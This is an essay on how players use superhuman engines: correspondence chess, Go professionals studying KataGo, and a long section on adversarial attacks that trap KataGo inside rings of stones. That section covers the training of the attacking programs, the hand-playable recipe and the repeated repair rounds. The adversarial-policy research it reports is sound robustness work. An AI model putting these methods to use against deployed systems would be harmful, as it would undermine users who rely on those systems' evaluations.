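In 1998, after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, a month after Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, and Kasparov concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines.

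Kasparov's 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* attributes the amateurs' success to their skill at directing their computers to look deeper at the right positions. In his view, weak players with a machine and a good method had outperformed both a strong computer alone and strong players with a machine and a poor method. Human guidance helped so much because the engines of 2005 still missed a lot that they could find when a skilled person directed them.

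### Correspondence chess as a test

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. Everyone has access to the same programs, databases of millions of games, and endgame tablebases, so a player who always follows the engine should get about the same results as everybody else. Any player who could tell when the engine was wrong should win more often.

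Top correspondence chess players used to win many more of their games. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. Jon Edwards, an American who has played at a high level for decades, finished nine wins ahead in a North American event as late as 1996. He later won the 32nd world championship with only two wins, one of them decided by a clerical error. Edwards describes the change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), where he notes that strong events now regularly end without a single win.

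When Edwards checked his early correspondence games with neural-network engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them. His opponents were making errors too, which gave a stronger player chances to win, so the old results don't mean that people used to play better.

Edwards also gives an example of a player rightly rejecting an engine's evaluation. In an earlier game, playing White against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, he reached a position discussed in a 2014 opening book. The book covered only castling on move 21, which engines of the time also favoured. Castling leads to an ending in which White is a pawn ahead and each side has a queen and a bishop, with the bishops on opposite colours.

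White's extra pawn is worthless in that position because Black can build a fortress on the dark squares, which White's bishop can't reach. Engines of the time included the pawn in their evaluations but failed to detect the fortress.

Edwards instead moved his rook to b5, offering to exchange it. When Black took, White recaptured with a pawn that soon became a passed pawn, with no black pawn ahead of it on its own file or the neighbouring ones. After further captures, the material was level. A program that mainly counted material within its search would not have rated this above being a pawn up. But each side still had a second rook, and after the queens were exchanged, White's rook could attack on the dark squares that his bishop couldn't reach. Black had to guard against the passed pawn while White's king and rook attacked Black's other pawns. Black resigned on move 77.

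The win came more than 50 moves after the decision, much further ahead than the engines could search. Edwards could decide without calculating that far because he knew that one ending was a dead draw and judged that the other offered real winning chances. He then had weeks to check his judgment. He overruled the engines in a kind of position where they recognisably fail, and he knew why they were failing.

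Edwards's 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, the reigning Russian correspondence champion, shows a person and an engine working together. On move 12 Edwards played his bishop to d3, which at first appears to lose a piece. Engines rejected the move after a short search. But at the end of the seemingly losing line, White wins by capturing on h7 with the bishop, and the engine confirmed the idea once Edwards showed it that position. He calls the move "human inspired and computer confirmed". A month later the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

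Both games come from before neural-network engines, and Edwards says everything has changed since. His example from the world championship final, against Sergey Osipov, shows how little was left for the human player to contribute. Edwards chose an opening that Osipov had previously handled inaccurately and that would lead to a fixed pawn structure, in which Edwards could manoeuvre for a long time. He planned to induce Osipov, who was playing Black, to advance the b-pawn step by step to b3, and then to double his own rooks on the g-file for a decisive attack.

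Getting the pawn to b5 took 37 moves of manoeuvring. Edwards believed he could force it further, but not within the 50 moves that the rules allow without a capture or pawn move. He tried another plan, and the game was drawn after 119 moves. The game could not test Edwards's judgment about whether the original plan would have won without the fifty-move rule.

The results show that overruling the engine hardly ever wins a game any more, even for experts who have days to check their reasons. An expert who overruled a current engine on instinct during a five-hour game would have much less evidence for the decision. The draws don't prove that nobody ever finds a better move than the engine, because a slightly better move in a drawn position still leads to a draw if the opponent's engine defends accurately.

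Edwards thinks the main remaining hope of winning may be to build small advantages through long manoeuvres in fixed structures, as he tried against Osipov. Players still choose the openings, study their opponents' past games and decide which positions the engine should spend more time on. At its 2023 congress, the ICCF considered a new tiebreaker to encourage more competitive play.

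## Go: how professionals study with programs they cannot fully follow

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. Go players had about two years to get used to strong programs, compared with decades for chess players. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and by 2018 anyone with a good graphics card could run a program stronger than any professional.

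South Korean professionals today use KataGo, a free program that learned by self-play, more than any other program. According to Michelle Kim's *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (MIT Technology Review, 2026), they copy its opening moves and try to work out why it chose them, but often can't.

### What the program shows

KataGo marks its top-rated move with a blue spot and shows a win rate for each move it considers. The win rate is roughly how often the player would win if the program played both sides from there. KataGo also estimates the final score in points and which player will control each part of the board at the end.

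The score estimate is useful when one side is far ahead. If a player leading by 30 points makes a careless move that loses ten, the win rate may stay at 99%, but the estimated lead drops to 20. Programs trained only to win have a related problem when they are far behind. According to the trading firm Jane Street, where KataGo began as a project, these programs then evaluate nearly every move as losing and play extremely badly.

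Like a chess engine, KataGo gives no reasons for its moves. Kim Chae-young, one of the best female players in the world, told MIT Technology Review that the intuition she had built over the years "turned out to be wrong". She says learning from KataGo is more about developing a gut feeling than reasoning through each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that top players can imitate the program's moves but have not yet worked out the principles behind them.

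Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, starts every morning with KataGo and spends most of his waking hours on it before a match. His moves matched the program's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all the players studied. MIT Technology Review attributes these figures to a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (baduk is Korean for Go). Newspapers still quote them as current.

Even Shin chose a different move from the program most of the time. Several moves are often about equally good, so a different move isn't necessarily a mistake. A single percentage also doesn't show where the matches occur, and a move he had memorised at home counts as much as one he found at the board.

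### What professionals gained

Professionals now play better, as measured by the programs themselves. Bilalić and colleagues summarise an early study by Choi and colleagues, which found that the quality of professionals' moves was fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years, at a gain of about two percentage points. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

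Bilalić and colleagues found that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. This natural experiment is the best evidence that the programs caused the improvement, although military service may also have reduced other kinds of practice.

The largest study of move quality, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023), examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to estimate the win rate after each move and compared it with the win rate after the program's own choice, which took 58 billion hypothetical positions. Professionals' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also chose previously unseen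 moves more often, and these novelties became associated with better decisions.

These studies grade players using the same kind of program the players learned from. This is reasonable because the programs are much stronger than the players. But if the programs all misjudge a position in the same way, copying that mistake raises a player's grade.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, looked at the opening in more detail. Over centuries, players have developed standard corner sequences, called joseki, that are supposed to give both sides a fair result. The researchers defined a joseki as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board and tracked how often professionals used each one in nearly 70,000 games from 2003 to 2021. They compared the years before and after February 2017, when the program Leela became publicly available.

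| | Before February 2017 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pattern that later became the most popular | about 0% | up to 18.7% |
| Combined share of the four most common patterns | 8–13% | up to 37% |
| Chance that two patterns picked at random are the same | about 0.5% | about 5% |

Professionals quickly gave up the patterns that had dominated before. The new ones are better balanced, according to the program's win rates. The study has no comparison group, but pattern use had been so stable for so long that another cause of the change is unlikely.

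The strongest players changed most. By 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns used by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think that strong players benefit more from unexplained advice because they can work out what a move means and how to continue. Top players may also study more.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examines 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 and finds that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but both can be right because Beheim counts only the first two moves of each game, before any corner pattern has had time to develop.

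In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (October 2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues looked beyond the opening and measured the "tension" of positions. A position has high tension if many parts of the board depend on one another, so that a single move can affect several fights at once. They had KataGo predict who would own each point, added a stone at random, and checked which groups and disputed areas changed together, repeating this many times for each position.

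Tension in top professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, started rising after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high since. Professionals now play positions nearly as tense as those in games between copies of the program Leela Zero. But human error rates rise steadily through the middle of the game as fights accumulate, while the engines' seem to stay low.

The paper's title overstates its evidence. The rise in tension began eight years before AlphaGo, when the best programs were still far weaker than professionals, so something else probably started it. Higher tension also isn't in itself a sign of skill. Beginners' games are the tensest, because beginners get into messy fights at close range, and tension falls as amateurs improve. The study does show that professionals now leave more fights unsettled than they used to, which is also how the engines play.

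### Did players learn anything beyond the opening?

In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive Go player TuesdayBornWhale (2025) thinks that data from Minkyu Shin and colleagues suggest AI has had a minimal effect on human performance. On this reading, professionals have improved only in roughly the first 60 moves, where they can reproduce memorised lines, and play no better than before AlphaGo in the later part that usually decides the game. The games in Shin Jin-seo's 2026 match that went to a final count lasted 299 and 221 moves, so 60 moves can be about a fifth of a game.

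Minkyu Shin's team considered memorisation and, according to Scientific American, found that it would not completely explain the better decisions and was unlikely to explain the increase in novelty. Memorisation could still explain most of the improvement in decisions. The novelty finding is also weaker evidence against memorisation than it seems, because a player may have already seen a move on a screen at home even if it is new to the tournament records.

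I find a different reply more convincing: the later positions may have become harder.

If professionals now keep more fights open at once, as Cerioli and colleagues found, making the same number of mistakes as before would be an improvement. A good test would compare professionals' errors before and after 2016 in equally tense positions.

Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time thinking about the standard patterns and more about the later, unpredictable stages. The extra time should have improved the later moves even if players had learned nothing from the programs, so the lack of improvement there is more surprising.

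The opening may also be where players can most easily absorb a program's knowledge. The same corner positions recur often, so a player can study one for hours and expect to use the result, whereas a middle-game position may never come up again. Players who learn which corner sequences are good gain real knowledge, even if it doesn't carry over to the rest of the game.

How players use the program probably also matters. The essayist Henrik Karlsson cites an argument by Minkyu Shin and two co-authors that Leela Zero helped because, unlike AlphaGo, it showed the reasoning behind a move, in the form of the sequences it predicted would follow. A reader commenting on Karlsson's essay found querying a program this way a big help, provided the player is strong enough to judge many of its answers. That fits the finding that the best professionals changed their openings most.

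Overall, the evidence that programs improved professionals' openings is strong. The evidence that they improved professionals' judgment in unfamiliar positions is weak so far.

### Trusting a move without understanding it

A professional can be right to trust KataGo's move and still do badly by playing it, because the win rate is estimated as if the program will also choose all the moves that follow.

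Suppose KataGo gives move A a win rate of 55% and move B 53%. Move A works only if the player finds three difficult follow-up moves, and missing any of them lowers the win rate to 35%. Move B requires no difficult follow-ups. If the player has an 80% chance of finding each follow-up to A, the chance of finding all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The player's chance of winning with A is then about 0.51 × 55% + 0.49 × 35%, or 45%. This player should therefore choose B, even though KataGo correctly ranks A higher.

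As in chess, memorised follow-ups stop helping once the opponent leaves the expected line. If the opponent has three sensible replies at every turn, a player has nine lines to remember after two turns and 59,049 after ten. But a player who understands that a sequence gives up the corner for strength towards the centre can look for a reply that uses that strength, even against a move they have never seen.

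In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul. He started with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate while he was thinking. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (Yangcheng Evening News, 羊城晚报, 2026) reports that KataGo opened with rare moves and that the third move of the first game took him completely by surprise. He said that all his preparation had become useless within two moves.

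Shin made no clear mistake in the opening, but his lead gradually shrank. On move 90 he made a small mistake, KataGo exploited it immediately, and he lost. He said the early surprise had unsettled him and kept him from playing at his own pace. Losing his preparation did not directly cause his defeat, but it meant he had to solve unfamiliar problems for the rest of the game.

For the second game, he chose a very large standard pattern that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up, according to Yangcheng Evening News. The memorised moves helped because he used them to reduce the number of unfamiliar positions he would face. He won by 4.5 points, after giving back about 12 of his initial 17. He also won the third game, by 11.5 points, and with it the match (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수*).

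The newspaper also describes how the program's reputation affects its opponents. When a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, a human player assumes it has an answer ready and usually avoids the fight. Avoiding the fight is sensible most of the time, but it also protects the program when its move was a mistake.

### The hardest Go problem

Programs have overlooked things in large fights. In 2019, Jane Street described certain unusual shapes and fights across long distances as known weaknesses of otherwise superhuman programs. People could sometimes outplay the programs in those situations.

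Both weaknesses matter in problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Inoue Dōsetsu Inseki, then the strongest recognised player in Japan, compiled it and probably composed many of the problems. In problem 120, the board is partly filled, Black is to play, and the solver must find the result if both sides play perfectly. Many consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. People have spent years on it and published books about it, and in the best line they had found, Black won by 3 points.

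Ordinary programs failed almost completely on the problem. They train on games that start from an empty board, where shapes like these hardly ever arise. The main line includes a rare standoff between groups, called a hanezeki, and the programs missed many of the key moves. General knowledge of good shape doesn't help much, because a single empty point next to a large group can decide a fight, and an early choice can matter 100 moves later.

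Searching further ahead does not easily make up for this, as Facebook AI (2019) explained when discussing why its program ELF OpenGo had trouble with ladders. A ladder is a long chase across the board in which nearly every move is forced, so people can quickly see how it ends. The program's search samples likely moves. If it picks the right move 90% of the time, it gets 50 in a row right only about 0.5% of the time.

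Jane Street's researchers tried training KataGo on the problem itself. They trained the program's strongest network for another week on 28 graphics processors. About 70% of the training games started from problem 120, and the rest were ordinary games to preserve its general skill. Most of the games from the problem began partway through, in positions from earlier human solutions or from lines KataGo had come to prefer. The researchers did not indicate which moves people thought were best.

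The problem asks for the exact score, not just the winner, so the researchers gave one side bonus points in each game to make KataGo rate the position as about even. A player then needed every available point to win.

During the week, KataGo's preferred line kept changing between variations that people already knew. It did not find the guzumi, one of the strangest moves in the human solution, until the last few days. By the end, it had confirmed most of the surprising tactics that people had discovered and found what appear to be a few mistakes in their side lines. It also suggested three new moves along the main line. With these, White wins by 2 points, or at least by 1, instead of losing by 3. The exact margin is uncertain partly because the program did not yet support Japanese rules, which often give a score one point different from the rules it used.

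The new answer has not been proved. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, made a preliminary analysis of the new variations, and early human study seemed to support them. Jane Street also released the trained network so that anyone could use it to look for mistakes in its own answers. To do this, a player picks a move that KataGo recommends, tries the most awkward replies, and lets the program search again from the resulting position. In a few lines, this showed that the program's first estimate had been badly wrong. In others, the program settled on the right move only after searching tens of thousands of positions.

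People are useful in this work because they can make the program examine a reply it would otherwise dismiss. In self-play, the same network chooses the moves for both sides, so if it overlooks a move for White, it never learns to answer that move as Black. Training on problem 120 fixed that weakness for one position, but KataGo had another weakness, discovered later, that amateurs could exploit in ordinary games.

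## Go: a simple trick that beats superhuman programs, and the attempts to repair it

In 2022, a program that plays Go about as well as a beginner learned to beat KataGo in almost every game. It is an adversary, meaning a program trained only to beat one particular opponent. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones that KataGo evaluates as safe, and then captures the ring. Strong amateurs can use the same trick without a computer. Several repairs by KataGo's developer and outside researchers have made the trick harder to use but have not eliminated it.

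### Liberties, eyes and capturing races

A group's liberties are the empty points next to it that the opponent must fill to capture it. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. The opponent can normally play there only to capture the group by filling its last liberty. A group with two eyes always has another liberty, so the opponent can never capture it, and players call it alive. A group that can't make two eyes is dead unless it escapes or captures some of the stones around it.

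Sometimes two groups enclose each other and neither has two eyes. The players then race to fill each other's liberties, one per move, and the group with more liberties usually wins. A player who overestimates their own liberties may play elsewhere instead of saving the group while there is still time.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained the adversary by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the researchers wanted it to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network about any position but had no access to the network's internal settings.

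An untrained program loses almost every game to KataGo, so it has difficulty learning from those games. The adversary therefore trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. Once it could beat the newest network, the researchers gradually raised KataGo's visits, the number of positions it evaluates before each move.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A Go game ends when both players pass, and the adversary was ahead on points then under the computer rules in use. In 250 test games, KataGo's network, playing without search, estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% after its last move in every game, but it won three. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points one move before losing by 86.

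This trick stopped working once KataGo searched as few as 32 positions per move. The researchers also blocked it by adding a simple rule against early passing. They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, and that adversary learned to use the ring.

Its training took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, by Wang and colleagues' estimate. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the share at 10%, because they estimated a higher cost for KataGo. The adversary used 600 visits per move in these tests against KataGo without the passing rule:

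| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes stronger than any person at around 128 visits. With 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move even on expensive home hardware.

The adversary is a poor player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it as both Black and White. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but ordinary amateurs beat the adversary, so it can't be winning through general skill.

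### How KataGo loses a won game

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, analysed the adversary's games. In a typical one, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move:

1. The adversary opened with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was over 90%, and a strong human player would also have had a large advantage.
2. On move 20, the adversary began building a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards, this group was dead. Elsewhere it stayed close to the edges and let KataGo dominate the centre.
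3. KataGo's stones enclosed the small group and joined up behind it, forming a ring.
4. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside. This took more than 100 moves, and KataGo did nothing to stop it.
5. On move 189, the adversary closed the trap. Until then, KataGo could have saved the ring with a straightforward move that someone who had played for a few months might have found.

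KataGo's estimate of its winning chances gave no useful warning of these losses. It typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture, long after the ring could no longer be saved. The adversary's estimates for the same games changed much more gradually and were less confident.

Someone watching KataGo's win rate would have seen one of the most reassuring numbers it can show. That number is trustworthy in ordinary games, and checking it against past results would not have exposed the problem. Suppose the leading side wins 99,000 of 100,000 ordinary games that KataGo rates at 99%. If one game in a thousand contained a misjudged ring and the leader lost all of those, the total would fall to about 98,900, or 98.9%, and nobody would notice the difference.

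### Why rings confuse the program

David Wu, KataGo's developer, offered an explanation in the comments on a 2023 forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning that each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Such a network could count a long group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own liberties.

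This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree, because every total eventually reaches an end. In a ring, the total can come back to where it started and count the same liberties again. Suppose a black ring has five liberties and the white stones around it have eight, so Black is losing the race. If the network counts the ring's liberties twice, it gets ten, evaluates the race as won, and plays elsewhere.

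Wu said he was more than 70% confident that something like this was happening. The post's author had doubted the explanation because KataGo solves simpler problems in which the liberties lie inside a group. Wu replied that the errors appear specifically when there is a large ring. In many of the misjudged positions, editing the board to break the ring removed the error, even if the inner group remained surrounded.

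Tseng and colleagues give an example of this on a small board, using a different network they had trained. Black was winning, but the network gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. After they swapped one stone to break the ring, White's average fell to 1.7%.

According to Wu, large rings that are not already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case occurs only every few years. KataGo therefore had little to gain in training from a more complicated method that also counts rings correctly.

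In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu described a second rule of thumb that fails in rings. An eye is "false" if the opponent can force its owner to fill it by threatening to capture part of the group around it. Players usually check the four points diagonally next to the eye, and if the opponent controls at least two of them, the eye is normally false.

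A group that loops back on itself can have two eyes that look false by this rule and still live. Each part of the loop touches both eyes, so the opponent can't threaten to capture it even after filling every liberty outside. Players call this shape a two-headed dragon. It tricks people at first too, but Wu says they usually understand it soon after someone explains it.

### More thinking helps but is not a cure

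Search should correct a network's mistakes, because a program that looks far enough ahead will find the moves that capture the ring. Wang and colleagues tested this on ten positions from games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits per move, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. In each position, KataGo had missed a winning move. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of the ten.

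The final version of the adversary trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits and learned to set deeper traps. In games against KataGo with 10 million visits, the last chance to save the ring came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the games with less search. The researchers also gave KataGo 1 billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits per move, and it chose a losing move in all five.

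A user who doubts KataGo's evaluation of a ring may get the same wrong answer after letting it run overnight. Searching longer is a sensible check in ordinary positions, but here the search relies on the same network that misjudges the ring. Unless the search follows the right moves all the way to the capture, the network keeps returning the same mistaken evaluation.

Consulting another program doesn't help much either, because programs that agree about a ring may share the same mistake. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the adversary was predicting their moves as if they were KataGo, and a beginner would be expected to win no games. Other people have used rings to beat the programs FineArt and Sai. Wu also tried ring positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo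 and MiniGo, and found that all three misjudged them badly.

### Beating the program by hand

Pelrine learned the trick by studying the adversary's games, then used it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on KGS, which had no connection to the research team. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched 100,000 positions per move.

He then gave the KGS bot a head start of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. With nine stones, a human professional would be practically certain to beat any opponent. Shin Jin-seo lost a game in his 2026 match despite a two-stone head start.

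*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives a short recipe for the method. The player makes a small group inside the opponent's territory, with just enough room to live, and lets the program surround it. The player then loosely surrounds the program's stones and starts filling their liberties. The player carries on even if the race looks hopeless by a normal count, because the program will often spend its moves elsewhere.

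The trick still requires a good player. According to the post, Pelrine was an estimated 6-dan amateur when he was active, comparable to an international master in chess. He had to keep the program's stones from breaking out and secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. But he was far weaker than the professionals KataGo beats, and he had learned a general idea rather than a memorised sequence of moves.

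### Training KataGo on examples of the trick

The obvious repair is to train KataGo on more rings. In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions with a ring already on the board. He chose these positions from the adversary's games and spent hours adding variations by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. Players online found more kinds of ring, and the share of games starting from ring positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

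The repair worked against the original adversary. By May 2023, the adversary won only 5.9% of its games against KataGo's network alone and none of 400 when KataGo used search. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program. It still captured rings, in a slightly different way, and won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 against KataGo with 100,000 visits.

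Tseng and colleagues tested the repair again after KataGo had been training on rings for a year. Training the adversary further, with only 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence, raised its win rate against the December 2023 version from 0% to 92%. The win rate fell when KataGo searched more, to 65% at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

The researchers also trained an adversary from an early version of the original, before it had settled on rings, to look for a different attack. It found what they call the "gift attack", which relies on a rule in many versions of Go that forbids moves that recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary sets up a situation in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but that move is illegal because it would repeat an earlier position. As a result, one of the adversary's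 dead groups comes back to life.

The gift attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. The mistake is strange, because KataGo had trained with the repetition rule and its network's input marks the forbidden moves. Even without the rule, KataGo would have gained nothing from the gift. But the attack is more fragile than the ring attack and quickly stops working above about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could make it work against KataGo's network alone but failed at 256 and 512 visits.

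In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack no longer won any of 200 test games, and the ring attack's win rate against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 adversary against the May version, using less than 1% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary began building larger, elongated rings and won 75% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 56% when it searched 65,536. Pelrine copied this attack and beat the December 2023 version on his third attempt, when it was searching 4,096 positions per move.

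Each repair worked against the examples it was based on but failed against a new variation. A person who knows how to defend against one ring can almost certainly defend against the others, because people see them all as the same trick. KataGo seems to have learned many specific kinds of ring without learning the general idea. Wu had taught KataGo problem 120 in a similar way, by training it on that one position.

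### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Waiting for people to find each new variation is slow, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process. They trained the 2022 version of KataGo against the adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. Whenever KataGo was the one being trained, it played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at normal Go.

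With at least a little search, each new version of KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones, though it still lost a few percent of these games. The adversaries kept changing the size and position of the ring and the shape of the small group inside it, but they always used a ring.

The ninth adversary, which trained against the final defended version of KataGo, won 59% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits and 42% when it had 65,536. Training the adversary took about a quarter of the computing power used for that version of KataGo.

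The researchers also trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. With 5% of the defended program's computing power, it won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 visits. It got KataGo to build a ring held together by "bamboo joints", pairs of stones with a gap between them that the opponent normally can't cut. At the end it threatened to cut one. KataGo connected its stones, which filled one of the ring's last liberties and let the adversary capture the whole ring.

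However, this adversary won only 4% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The nine rounds had therefore helped, since a new attack trained with little compute rarely beat a deep search. But they had also made the defended program slightly weaker at normal Go, and it lost 66% of its games to the version it had started from.

Tseng and colleagues still think training against a large enough collection of attacks might solve the problem, but finding the attacks is the bottleneck. Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences.

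### A different kind of network

Convolutional networks may count rings wrongly because they pass information from neighbour to neighbour, so another design might do better. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a network in which every part of the board can exchange information directly with every other part. It learned entirely by playing itself. With a large search it reached roughly the level of the best human players, and it won two of three games against professionals.

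The original adversary, which had never played this program, still won 2.5% of games against it when the program searched 512 positions per move. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games even when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. Pelrine beat the program by hand at that setting and found it the easiest of the repaired programs to trick. During training, the program had also become more vulnerable to rings as it got stronger at normal Go.

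This result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause, though they may still make the problem worse. Wu's other point, that rings are too rare in training, applies to both designs. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the problem because both sides misjudge rings in the same way, so the program rarely loses a game that would train it to handle them carefully.

The program's one loss to a professional also fits this explanation. Its opponent chose the Flying Dagger, an extremely complicated corner opening that early versions of KataGo had misplayed too. Wu fixed that weakness by adding positions to KataGo's training. The new program trained without those positions and developed the same weakness.

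A network that combines convolutional and transformer layers resists the ring attack better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that this design lowered the average probability of falling for the attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. The paper leaves tests with other attacks to future work. Every earlier repair looked good until someone trained a new adversary against it, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more than 23.91% of the time.

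The latest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to current versions. KataGo has since released transformer networks. AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they give stronger analysis and misread complicated fights less often. The earlier experiment gives no reason to expect the new design alone to fix the problem with rings.

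In the Go Magic interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. He still considers the research problem unsolved. Rings vary in size, the number and location of their liberties, the kinds of eyes they have, and the number of other groups fighting nearby. There are too many combinations for training to cover, so KataGo will still get some wrong.

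### What this means for players who rely on KataGo

Very little changes for someone studying normal games. Dangerous rings of stones are so rare that a player could use KataGo for years without seeing one, and overruling it more often in other positions would only lead to worse moves.

When a ring does appear, the player can see it on the board and knows to check whether it has two eyes and, if not, how many liberties it and the stones around it have. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can handle these attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. This is a rare case in which a much weaker player has good reason to trust their own count over a program's 99% estimate.

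Players could learn this quickly only because somebody had already found the weakness. KataGo came out in 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited rings until three years later, when their adversary, a program built only to make KataGo lose, did so. Their team, which includes a Go expert, had not known about the weakness either. People who want KataGo's advice on good moves have no reason to spend a hundred moves building a trap that would fail against a beginner.

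The remaining errors may be harder to recognise. In 2022, KataGo misjudged most large rings, so "be careful with large rings" was an excellent rule. KataGo now gets most of them right, so a player who always assumes it is wrong about rings will often be mistaken. When a ring appears, it now makes more sense to count liberties carefully than to reject the program's evaluation outright.

### Does KataGo deserve to be called superhuman?

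*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that Go programs are probably not superhuman, because a strong amateur can beat them reliably. Its author points out that players win by knowing things their opponents don't, and that the score doesn't depend on where they learned them. A chess player who uses a computer to find a flaw in Magnus Carlsen's favourite opening still gets credit for winning.

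A commenter called this framing misleading because the person is carrying out a strategy that another program discovered at great expense. The commenter argued that if someone could query a perfect simulation of Carlsen millions of times and train a program to defeat it, whether that person had really beaten Carlsen would be debatable. The commenter also objected that the trick worked only against KataGo, but withdrew this objection after one of the researchers described the results against other programs.

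The author replied that Pelrine had to understand a general idea and apply it in new positions, as he would with advice from a human trainer. The author also doubted that anyone would find a comparable flaw in Carlsen's play. A computer might well find weaknesses in it, but only another top grandmaster could exploit them, whereas a beginner-level program can exploit KataGo's.

Both sides agree on what happened in the games but disagree about which opponents should count. KataGo is far better than anyone who plays normally, so it is superhuman on average. But versions from before the repairs lost to players well below professional level who knew the trick. Calling KataGo "superhuman" or "not superhuman" without specifying the opponent hides this difference.

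Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call human-robust. In their definition, an all-knowing observer can hand some of a program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program is human-robust if there is no point at which that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better than the program. None of the programs they tested meets this standard, because an amateur who took over at the right moment would save the ring.

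The definition assumes that an observer tells the person when to take over, but real users have no such observer. Before 2022, any amateur could have saved KataGo's ring of stones, but nobody would have known that it needed saving.

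## AlphaFold: how the confidence scores are made and how well they hold

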